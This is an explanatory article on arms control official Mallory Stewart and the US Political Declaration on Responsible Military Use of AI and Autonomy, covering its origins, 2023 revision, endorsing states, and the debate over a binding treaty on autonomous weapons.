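# Mallory Stewart on military AI norms and the US Political Declaration

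## Stewart's career and the Declaration she promoted

Mallory Stewart, an American arms control lawyer, was US Assistant Secretary of State for arms control from April 2022 to January 2025. During those years the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration), a short set of practices for armed forces that build and use AI. Her bureau at the State Department issued the first text, and she promoted the Declaration while in office. Governments can endorse it publicly, but it creates no legal duties. Many governments and campaign groups want a binding treaty instead, at least for autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated.

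Most of Stewart's earlier work concerned agreements about weapons: how to write them, and how to tell whether other states were keeping them.

### From treaty law to emerging technology

Stewart left the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser in 2002, partly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, she told senators in her *Opening Statement for Mallory Stewart* (2021). From 2004 she specialised in arms control and nonproliferation treaties. Her written answers in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* (2021), the record of her confirmation hearing, give the fullest account of that period. She was lead lawyer for the delegations that negotiated missile defence agreements with Poland and Romania. She also gave legal support to the talks on New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic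 nuclear warheads each and expired in February 2026. Her work also covered what she called "rules of responsible behavior in emerging technology domains", so she knew the approach behind the Declaration long before 2023.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. Accounts of Stewart's role vary. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*, a career biography, calls her the lead lawyer, while Mohammed (2021), in *Biden taps lawyer Mallory Stewart for U.S. arms control post*, calls her "an architect" of the framework. Stewart described her role more modestly to senators, saying she had been involved in the negotiations and in building the arrangements at the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to implement the framework.

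Syria joined the OPCW to avert American military action, and later said that it had destroyed all the stockpiles it had declared. Yet in April 2020, as Mohammed recounts, OPCW investigators reported that Syrian military aircraft had dropped sarin and chlorine bombs on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. The case can support either side in a comparison of treaties with looser commitments, because legal duties and inspectors did not prevent the attack, but a treaty body's investigators established what had happened.

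From 2015 to 2017 Stewart was deputy assistant secretary for emerging security challenges and defence policy. She oversaw the office for emerging security challenges and the office for chemical and biological weapons. She led talks on space security with allies and supported a similar dialogue with China. She also managed production of the annual Compliance Report, in which the State Department tells Congress whether states are keeping their arms control commitments, and briefed foreign governments on its findings. She then led a centre for cooperative monitoring at Sandia, a US national laboratory, where she learned, in her words, "more about the technical side of verification and compliance". Verification is how states check that others are keeping their commitments. In January 2021 she joined the National Security Council at the White House as senior director for arms control, disarmament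 and nonproliferation.

At her hearing that October, senators asked her mostly about nuclear policy. Her written list of priorities still included "negotiation of effectively verifiable international agreements". It also included transparency and risk reduction, meaning practical steps, such as launch notifications, that make accidental or mistaken conflict less likely. For newer fields, she wrote instead of "creating norms of responsible behavior in space" and of grappling with cyber capabilities and other emerging technologies. The list did not mention AI by name.

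The hearing also shows the risk of reading official testimony as personal belief. When Senator Ted Cruz asked whether Stewart personally supported a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, she deferred to a Pentagon review then in progress. When Cruz pressed her, she said that the United States should consider how to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in deterrence while keeping its commitments to allies credible, but she would not choose between the policy options. In much of what she said about AI while in office, she was likewise presenting the administration's position.

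### The bureau she ran

The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, which Stewart took over in April 2022, negotiated arms control agreements, put them into effect and judged whether other states complied. According to figures she gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2021, the bureau had only the equivalent of 10.5 full-time staff checking compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, 3.5 for the Biological Weapons Convention and 1.25 for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bureau's staff drafted the compliance findings, other departments reviewed them, and the Director of National Intelligence had to agree.

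On 13 November 2023 the State Department renamed its Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed* quotes the official announcement, which gave the bureau a key role in establishing and promoting norms for outer space, cyberspace and AI. Verification remained one of the bureau's duties, though the new name omits the word. The department issued its press release on the revised Declaration the same day.

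Stewart resigned on 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, according to an Upper Valley Business Alliance (2025) notice for a talk. That April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to merge her former bureau with the one for nonproliferation. Kimball (2025) reported in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the department's capacity for arms control. The wider reorganisation had taken place by March 2026, when DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, testified to the Senate. Stewart had meanwhile joined the Council on Strategic Risks, a nonprofit security policy institute in Washington, as executive vice president. She is now its chief executive and a senior fellow at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, according to UNIDIR's *Mallory Stewart*.

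### Where the Declaration came from

The ideas in the Declaration predate Stewart's tenure and came mainly from the Pentagon. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, traces them to the Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy and to five ethical principles it adopted in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO then adopted principles that closely resembled these. The Declaration also drew on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which aims to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, a few weeks before the Declaration appeared.

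*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), shows the borrowing clearly. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not. They trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's principle of equity, which it repeats almost word for word. Their example of senior oversight is the directive's rule that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They credit the Declaration to civilian and military staff in the Defense and State Departments, and to allies and partners, without singling out any official.

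Stewart's superior, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins, launched the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the end of a two-day summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Corder (2023), in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, quotes Jenkins as speaking of "an obligation to create strong norms of responsible behavior". DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* noted that the document came out under the name of Stewart's bureau. About sixty governments at the summit, including China's, joined a separate, more general "call to action", which did not make them endorsing states of the Declaration.

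In May 2023 Stewart spoke about military AI to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva. She said that AI could help commanders "avoid unintended engagements and minimize civilian casualties", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The dangers she listed were poor design, inadequate testing and users who do not understand a system's limits, and the Declaration has a measure for each.

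### What endorsing states say they will do

The final text of the Declaration is two pages long and contains ten measures, which apply to every military use of AI. Steene and Jenks stress that the term "military AI capabilities" covers not only weapons but also payroll and accounting, recruitment and promotion, intelligence analysis, and software that advises commanders. A Pentagon news report, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), describes the scope in the same way. The measures therefore had to be general enough to apply to both a promotions database and a missile.

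Under the first measure, armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice. States should also take steps such as legal reviews, in which lawyers examine whether forces can use a system in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Steene and Jenks write that training in that law and channels for reporting violations would also count. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences. This oversight measure does not cover use in the field, which the measures on law, care and training address.

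The people who build and operate the systems should exercise appropriate care. Anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do. This is partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. States should also try to minimise unintended bias in the systems. The word "unintended" is deliberate, because some bias may be wanted. Steene and Jenks give the example of an army that might want its promotion software to favour officers with language skills.

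The engineering measures start with giving a system an explicit purpose, because engineers can test it properly only against a known task. Testing should continue throughout the system's life, and if the software keeps learning in service, the state should monitor it to check that critical safety features have not degraded. The system should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, where autonomy is itself the safety feature because software reacts faster than a human controller could.

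The methods, data and documentation behind a system should be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that nobody outside a country's defence establishment gains a right to inspect them.

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks defend the qualifier in the measures on testing and safeguards on the grounds that a failure that could kill people calls for stricter precautions than one that delays a payslip. That is reasonable for a text this broad, but it also means that two endorsing states could treat the same weapon very differently and both maintain that they were following the Declaration. None of the ten measures prohibits a weapon or requires a person to approve each attack.

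### How the text changed in 2023

The version that Jenkins launched had twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced. The revised text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates to 9 November 2023, has ten measures. The revision dropped the practice on human control over nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions to a separate list of things that endorsing states will do. It also changed the wording of the rest.

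| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI only in lawful ways | "Appropriate steps" so that forces use AI lawfully |
| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Omits that phrase |
| Audit | Methods should be auditable; no auditor named | Auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
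| Shutting a system down | States should build in the ability to do so | One example of a suitable safeguard |
| Exports | Discussions should cover exports of military AI | No mention |
| Training | Understand a system's capabilities and limits | Adds the aim of reducing automation bias |
| Civilians | No separate provision | Consider using AI to protect civilians better |

Most of these changes loosen the text, probably because the United States wanted more governments to endorse it and softer wording is easier to accept. The loss of "human judgment" matters most for autonomous weapons, because that phrase came closest to addressing how much a person must decide. The additions on automation bias and civilians tighten the text, though the one on civilians commits a state only to "consider" something.

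### Norms, political commitments and treaties

A norm is a shared public standard of acceptable state behaviour, whether or not it is law. A political commitment is a government's public promise to meet a standard. A government that breaks the promise may lose trust and standing, but the promise itself gives other states no legal claim. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that join it, and some treaties also provide for inspections.

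The Declaration is a political commitment through which the United States hoped to build norms. Steene and Jenks write that it neither changes the legal obligations of endorsing states nor adds new ones. Its wording reflects this, using "should" for the measures themselves and "must" only in the introduction, mostly for law that already binds states. Endorsing states do say that they "will" carry out the measures, announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. They also promise to keep talking to one another and to promote the measures to other governments. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* argues that the non-binding form gives militaries flexibility and implies that existing international law already regulates AI adequately. Supporters of a treaty dispute that existing law is adequate.

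States can check each other's promises even when those promises are not legally binding. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, and some states observe voluntary moratoria on testing instead. In 2021 Stewart's future bureau was funding about $1.3 million of projects to monitor those moratoria and two older test treaties, according to her answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. That year's Compliance Report found that Russia had carried out experiments with a nuclear yield since declaring its moratorium, and Stewart told the committee that she agreed with the finding. Foreign instruments can detect traces of a nuclear explosion, but the test records of a targeting program stay inside a defence ministry, and other governments know only what that ministry chooses to publish.

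## Stewart's case for agreeing norms first

Stewart argued for norms when new treaties with the other large nuclear powers looked unattainable. By May 2023 Russia had stopped complying with New START, and China was rapidly enlarging its nuclear forces with little explanation. In *Lecture at the South African Institute of International Affairs*, Stewart (2023) asked how anyone could reduce strategic risks if other nuclear-armed states would not engage. She answered in part that governments that want to control a risk should start without the others, by agreeing on what counts as responsible behaviour.

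### From a shared definition to isolation

Stewart argued that governments with a shared interest in controlling a risk should first agree on which behaviour is responsible. This matters most in what she called "gray zones", where a state can act dangerously without breaking any clear rule. The governments then endorse their definition publicly, through a declaration or a UN resolution, to show how many states accept it. Once they know where the others stand, they can coordinate their response to a breach. A state that ignores the standard then faces criticism from many countries at once, and the prospect of isolation may deter it. Stewart called this "normative deterrence".

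The plan does not need the consent of the most dangerous states. One government can block a treaty for years in a forum that works by consensus, but it cannot stop fifty others from publishing a joint standard. In her lecture, Stewart described how OPCW members worked around a Russian veto at the UN by setting up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The example only partly supports her case, because a treaty had already given those members an organisation to act through.

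In an April 2024 interview with *Arms Control Today*, Stewart said that the United States was not resisting binding agreements but wanted to establish "what is possible, verifiable, and achievable" first (Kimball and Giacomo, 2024, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*). On this view, agreeing on a narrow norm gives later treaty negotiators common terms to work with.

Stewart also wanted to preserve the benefits of AI. In her Geneva statement of May 2023, she said that AI could improve military logistics and give commanders a better picture of events, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. She added that it could make the use of force more precise, which could strengthen the legal protection of civilians, and that it could help solve difficult verification problems in arms control. One danger she named was that AI can generate information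 that is inaccurate, lacks context or is "completely made up". Someone who accepts that AI has these benefits and dangers will want armed forces to use it carefully and will see a general ban as a loss.

### The anti-satellite commitment

Stewart's model was the United States' promise in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which it said it wanted to make an international norm. These missiles fly from Earth to a satellite, and a destructive test breaks the target into fragments that can damage other spacecraft. China's test in January 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, of which over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

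Later that year the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution against such tests with about 155 votes in favour, by Stewart's count. South Africa was among the supporters, as she reminded an audience there. By April 2024, she told Kimball and Giacomo, 37 countries had also made a national statement or passed some form of domestic legislation. That is far fewer than voted for the resolution, which suggests that many governments were readier to endorse a standard than to bind themselves to it. Stewart hoped that more countries would write the commitment into their own law, which would make a binding international agreement easier to discuss.

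Stewart chose this kind of test partly because other states can watch the missile rise from Earth and then track the debris, which makes the commitment, in her words, "to a large degree verifiable". She returned to the example at Boston University on 18 November 2025, after leaving government. Salvador's *Pardee Welcomes Mallory Stewart to Discuss the Future of Arms Control* reports that she said unilateral commitments can encourage other countries to follow. She also questioned the "mantra" that non-binding agreements are weaker because nobody can verify them. The anti-satellite case supports her, as do the moratoria on nuclear testing, but it is little help in judging whether states will keep promises that outsiders cannot verify.

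The commitment also required the United States to give up little. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* pointed out that the country had not carried out an anti-satellite test since 2008, and the promise appeared to leave it free to attack one satellite with another or to fly missiles without hitting anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that debris-creating tests have little military value. States may therefore have joined because they were giving up almost nothing, so the number of pledges cannot show how many tests the norm prevented.

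A narrow norm can also fail to limit the wider competition. In January 2025 the White House ordered a missile defence system that would include interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026) argues in *Space security governance* that other states would see those interceptors as possible anti-satellite weapons, and that they could undermine talks on responsible behaviour in space. The United States could build them without breaking its promise not to carry out destructive tests from the ground.

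### Software leaves no debris

Foreign governments can't track military software the way they can track a debris cloud. If a strike kills civilians, they may see the damage, but from outside a software error can look the same as bad intelligence or a deliberate decision. To tell these apart, they would need test and training records that the Declaration leaves under the control of the state concerned.

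The anti-satellite commitment also rules out a single, recognisable act. The United States hoped that the Declaration would "define in far more granular detail" what irresponsible behaviour looks like, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). The final text instead lists good practices and often leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. A government that wanted to isolate an offender would first have to show that the offender's testing or training was inadequate, and it would probably lack both the evidence and an agreed threshold. The analogy is therefore weakest at the last step of Stewart's argument, where other states identify a breach and respond to it.

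Militaries may still follow AI norms out of self-interest, even if nobody is checking, because they have reason to avoid software that misidentifies targets or fails in combat. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, write that militaries currently want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) also draws on experience with drones to suggest that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may do more in practice than new law.

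Stewart gave Kimball and Giacomo an example that fits this account well. A military designs an AI system for one use, then moves it to a different setting during operations without changing it. Software tested on vehicles in open desert, for instance, might perform badly in a crowded city. Foreign governments would probably never learn of the switch, but a force that had recorded the system's purpose and trained operators to understand its limits would have a good chance of catching the mistake itself.

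Self-interest gives less protection to people on the other side of a conflict. A commander has strong reasons to fix software that endangers friendly troops, but may have weaker reasons to fix software that is fast and useful but sometimes targets foreign civilians by mistake. Outside pressure matters more for the second kind of problem, and Stewart's interviewers asked her about a current example.

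### Her answer on Lavender

In April 2024, journalists had just reported that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza and that people were not carefully reviewing its output. Kimball and Giacomo asked Stewart whether conduct of the kind described was the automation bias that the Declaration says states should avoid. They said they were not asking her to judge whether the reports were accurate.

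She replied that automation bias was something "we would hope countries can take steps to prevent", but said she could not speak specifically to the reports about Lavender. She then returned to the general principle that armed forces should understand the appropriate uses of AI and its risks.

Serving officials often avoid commenting on an ally's military operations, so Stewart's answer reveals little about her personal view. But it does show a difficulty with the argument she had made in South Africa, since public condemnation can deter only if governments are willing to condemn, even when the accused state is a friend. Israel had also made no promise under the Declaration that others could hold it to, because it was not an endorsing state. Carnegie Council reported that Chinese representatives at a summit in Seoul that September expressed worry about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, but they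 did so privately.

### Endorsements and working groups

No other country publicly joined the February 2023 version of the Declaration, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). After the United States revised the text that November, the State Department announced 47 endorsing states, as Vergun reported, and the number reached 54 by March 2024. More than half were European, but CNAS noted that the list extended well beyond America's treaty allies and included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic.

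On 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsing states, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By Stewart's count, 14 states attended as observers. Steene and Jenks had described the Declaration as the "beginning of a process", and the meeting was meant to start a regular dialogue about putting the measures into practice.

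The endorsing states divided the work among three groups, whose subjects Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute:

| Working group | Chairs | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Testing for defined uses, safeguards against errors, human override |
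| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, and documentation that a state's own auditors can use |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, unintended bias |

Stewart was especially pleased to have the support of Austria, which was also leading UN efforts on autonomous weapons and wanted binding rules. She took its participation as evidence that governments could support both approaches at once.

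Critics doubted that the group could do much. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called it "a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations" in remarks reproduced in Blaze Media's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. He commended the State Department for pursuing the subject, but saw the meeting as an exchange of information without policymaking and said that the countries whose military AI was most worrying were absent. An unnamed State Department official also described the aims modestly, as keeping governments focused on responsible AI and building their practical capacity.

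Growth then slowed. Palayer and Bruun counted 58 endorsing states at the end of December 2024, only four more than in March.

### The states that stayed out

China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had not joined the Declaration by the March 2024 meeting. Stewart's argument allows for this, because a norm can put pressure on states that reject it. But that pressure depends on those states caring what the members think, and these six could feel less isolated because the others also stayed out.

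Some governments also objected to the way Western states were making the rules. When the UN General Assembly considered a separate resolution on military AI in 2024, Russia complained that the resolution reflected the views of a non-inclusive group and could fragment existing negotiations. A UN report the next year recorded the milder concern that initiatives outside the UN, while useful, could undermine more inclusive efforts, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

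American officials sometimes made it harder for rivals to join the Declaration. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* quotes a late 2024 speech in which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks praised the Declaration and said that the values behind it "set us apart from our strategic competitors". Such language may help to hold allies together, but Beijing could hardly endorse a standard that Washington presented as proof of how the two countries differ.

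China's position on the summits on responsible military AI was less fixed. China joined the 2023 call to action in The Hague but rejected the second summit's text in Seoul, mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. After China declined to endorse the third summit's text in 2026, an analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* blamed vague principles and the lack of a mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology early.

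### What happened after January 2025

The Declaration lost its main sponsor when the Trump administration took office. Just Security wrote in February 2026 that the Declaration's process "stopped" with the change of administration, after holding one plenary meeting and creating the working groups.

The State Department carried out the planned merger of Stewart's former bureau in July 2025. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told senators that a new Bureau of Emerging Threats now led the department's work on security threats from AI. Its tasks included persuading other countries to treat American AI security as the "international gold standard" and making adversaries pay a price for malicious uses of AI. DiNanno also said that arms control arrangements offer only "the illusion of security" unless they are verifiable and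 enforceable, a test the Declaration would fail because it is neither.

The United States also changed how it voted. In 2024 it supported the UN resolution on military AI, which passed by 159 votes to 2. In October 2025 it opposed a follow-up resolution, arguing that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and American forces. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voting against, as Bruun and colleagues record.

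The vote tested Stewart's theory, though probably not in a way she wanted. It publicly showed broad support for talks on military AI and left her own country in a very small minority. Two months later the United States again declined to join a common text, at the third summit in the series, held in A Coruña, Spain. Isolation had not changed the policy of a powerful government that did not value the process, at least in that short time.

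| Summit | Governments endorsing the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 or 63, depending on the source | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Only around a third of the countries present endorsed the text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that, according to several attendees, tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign. American withdrawal therefore seems to have discouraged other governments from signing.

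Support for discussing the subject survived. The 2025 UN resolution received eight more votes than the previous one, although it called only for three days of informal talks. Detailed work on testing and training is harder to replace. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that middle powers could move some of the Declaration's capacity-building into the summits, which do not depend on American leadership.

### The argument in 2026

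Stewart has continued to make a similar case outside government. In Boston she said the Declaration was meant to give states a "basis to agree on a certain level of understanding" of the threats and how to approach them, and was never meant to ban AI from military use. She described the rules-based order as coming to an end, but said it was still important to strengthen norms.

Her next argument was about arms control in general. Nuffield College's *Rebuilding the Foundations of Arms Control* (2026), which announces her talk in Oxford on 2 December and does not mention AI, says she would consider whether practical steps to manage risk could make more ambitious agreements possible later. On this approach, a formal treaty need not come first. The reasoning starts from the incentives that rivals still have to prevent miscalculation and avoid a catastrophic war, even when they cannot agree on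 a treaty, and relies less on isolating offenders than her 2023 lecture did.

Small steps can still fail for the same reason as treaties. While in office, Stewart proposed that China and the United States notify each other of missile test launches, as China already does with Russia. She told Kimball and Giacomo that this was about as minimal as a proposal could be, and that China had not taken it up.

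## Autonomous weapons and the case for a binding treaty

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons is older than the Declaration. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and limits particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the UN expert group), which works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Many states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the international campaign Stop Killer Robots want binding rules.

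### What treaty supporters want

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Under his proposal, as *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* records, states would ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Supporters call this the two-tier approach.

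Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a stricter ban than some other supporters do, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. He would ban autonomous weapons that target people and systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His ban would cover a drone that hunts soldiers by itself, but a gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets would probably be regulated instead.

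Supporters make both practical and moral arguments. Human Rights Watch, which Edwards cites, warns that the weapons could misidentify targets, discriminate against vulnerable groups and leave nobody accountable when an attack goes wrong. Better testing and training, which the Declaration recommends, might reduce the errors but do not address the moral objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call for rules in August 2026, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

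The campaign therefore saw the Declaration as a diversion. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* ranked the Declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions, and complained that, like a Russian proposal, it offered no new international rules. The campaign also objected that the United States launched the Declaration a week before a conference in Costa Rica, where the campaign expected Latin American and Caribbean leaders to call for treaty negotiations. One campaign official called the Declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" the effort to reach a treaty. The timing is weak evidence of that intent, because the launch also coincided with the summit in The Hague. The Arms Control Association, which publishes *Arms Control Today*, judged the Declaration constructive but inadequate.

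### Stewart's position and her government's

In April 2024 Kimball and Giacomo asked Stewart whether the Declaration was compatible with the push for a legally binding agreement. "I actually see them all as consistent," she replied. She said the United States had supported both Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN and the UN expert group's discussions. She said the Declaration had a different purpose because it dealt with the risks of AI across all military uses. When they asked whether she saw a place for a binding agreement, she said, "Eventually, yes, if we can come to a consensus on the best path forward."

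This was a limited concession. Austria's 2023 resolution stressed an urgent need to address the weapons and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). It did not open treaty negotiations, so a government that opposed a treaty could still vote for it. Stewart also did not say whose consensus she meant. If she meant every major military power, Russia alone could delay that consensus indefinitely.

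The United States had stated its opposition more firmly the year before. That March, a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023), "It is not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument." In May 2023 the United States and six other countries proposed draft articles to the UN expert group, including one on prohibited weapons. The articles aimed to clarify what existing law already required, so Washington was willing to write down prohibitions as long as they were not new.

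Stewart's position was consistent with that policy, since "eventually" and "not the right time" can both be true, but she also accepted that a binding agreement could be the end point. In 2024, while she was in office, the US government told the UN that the expert group's mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", but diplomats use "instrument" for both binding and non-binding texts.

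### Whether states can define what they would ban

Stewart objected to an early treaty mainly because governments did not agree on what AI is. They needed to settle that, she said, "before we can embed it in a legally binding treaty". She compared it to the treaty on weapons in space that Russia and China have promoted since 2008. She told Kimball and Giacomo that the space treaty would be unenforceable because states had no common definition of a space weapon and no way to verify compliance. The difficulty is real, because a satellite that can approach another to repair it may also be able to damage it. Many governments still want to negotiate. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, for a resolution urging early work based on the updated draft of the space treaty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions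 of Its First Committee* (2025).

The parallel fits a treaty on all military AI better than the treaty on autonomous weapons that campaigners want. A weapon is autonomous because of what it does without a person, whether its software uses machine learning or fixed rules. The Declaration also defines AI loosely, as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. That definition is good enough for a list of good practices, but a court could hardly use it to decide whether a state had broken the law.

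States have no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon either, but they have come closer to one since Stewart spoke. In November 2024 the UN expert group provisionally agreed on a description, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduces, covering systems that can "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it without human intervention. By December 2025, the wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was "identify, select, and engage". The change could matter a great deal, because a government might argue that the later wording does not cover a weapon that chooses which vehicle to hit from a group a person has identified. The group also warned that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

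### Whether anyone could check compliance

Stewart said that she was sympathetic to countries that wanted a binding agreement, but that legal commitments should reflect "an ability to ensure compliance". That is hard with autonomous weapons, because the same drone might wait for an operator's approval in the morning and attack on its own in the afternoon after only a change to a software setting. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they would struggle to establish which setting an army used.

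The laws of war, however, already contain duties that foreign inspectors do not check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to review whether new weapons are lawful, as Human Rights Watch pointed out to the UN expert group in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). These reviews take place inside defence ministries. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work the same way, giving military lawyers a clear rule to apply and other governments a legal basis for complaint if evidence of a breach emerged.

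Unlike the voluntary Declaration, which also fails Stewart's test, an unverified treaty risks keeping a compliant state bound while a rival cheats. Breaking Defense describes a similar American fear that a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology only in the countries that complied. The risk matters more if an army gains a lot by removing the human operator, as it may where jamming cuts the radio link to a drone.

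### Whether law can keep up

Stewart argued that because AI changes so quickly, negotiators who fix its present form in a treaty may lock themselves "into a situation that evolves next week". She compared this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. She said states had needed to update those lists, and it was "great" that the treaty allowed them to.

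Her example also supports the case for a binding treaty, because it shows that such a treaty can adapt. The convention's basic ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it, so a newly invented nerve agent is already illegal. Negotiators could write a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, with a lasting rule about human control and a technical annex that members revise. The annex would be harder to write than a list of chemicals, which have known structures that a laboratory can test for.

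The United States made a stronger version of the argument in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes. The United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that such rules would avoid a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified one. Non-binding rules probably are faster to draft. But someone still has to update them, and the Declaration lost its sponsor in January 2025, little more than a year after its revision.

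### The General Assembly votes

Austria led a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly every year from 2023 to 2025. Governments vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed the states that opposed the first resolution or abstained, and did the same for the second in *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The United States is on neither list. The final vote counts for 2024 and 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and its 2025 successor.

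| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | United States in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Did not oppose or abstain |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Did not oppose or abstain |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Voted against |

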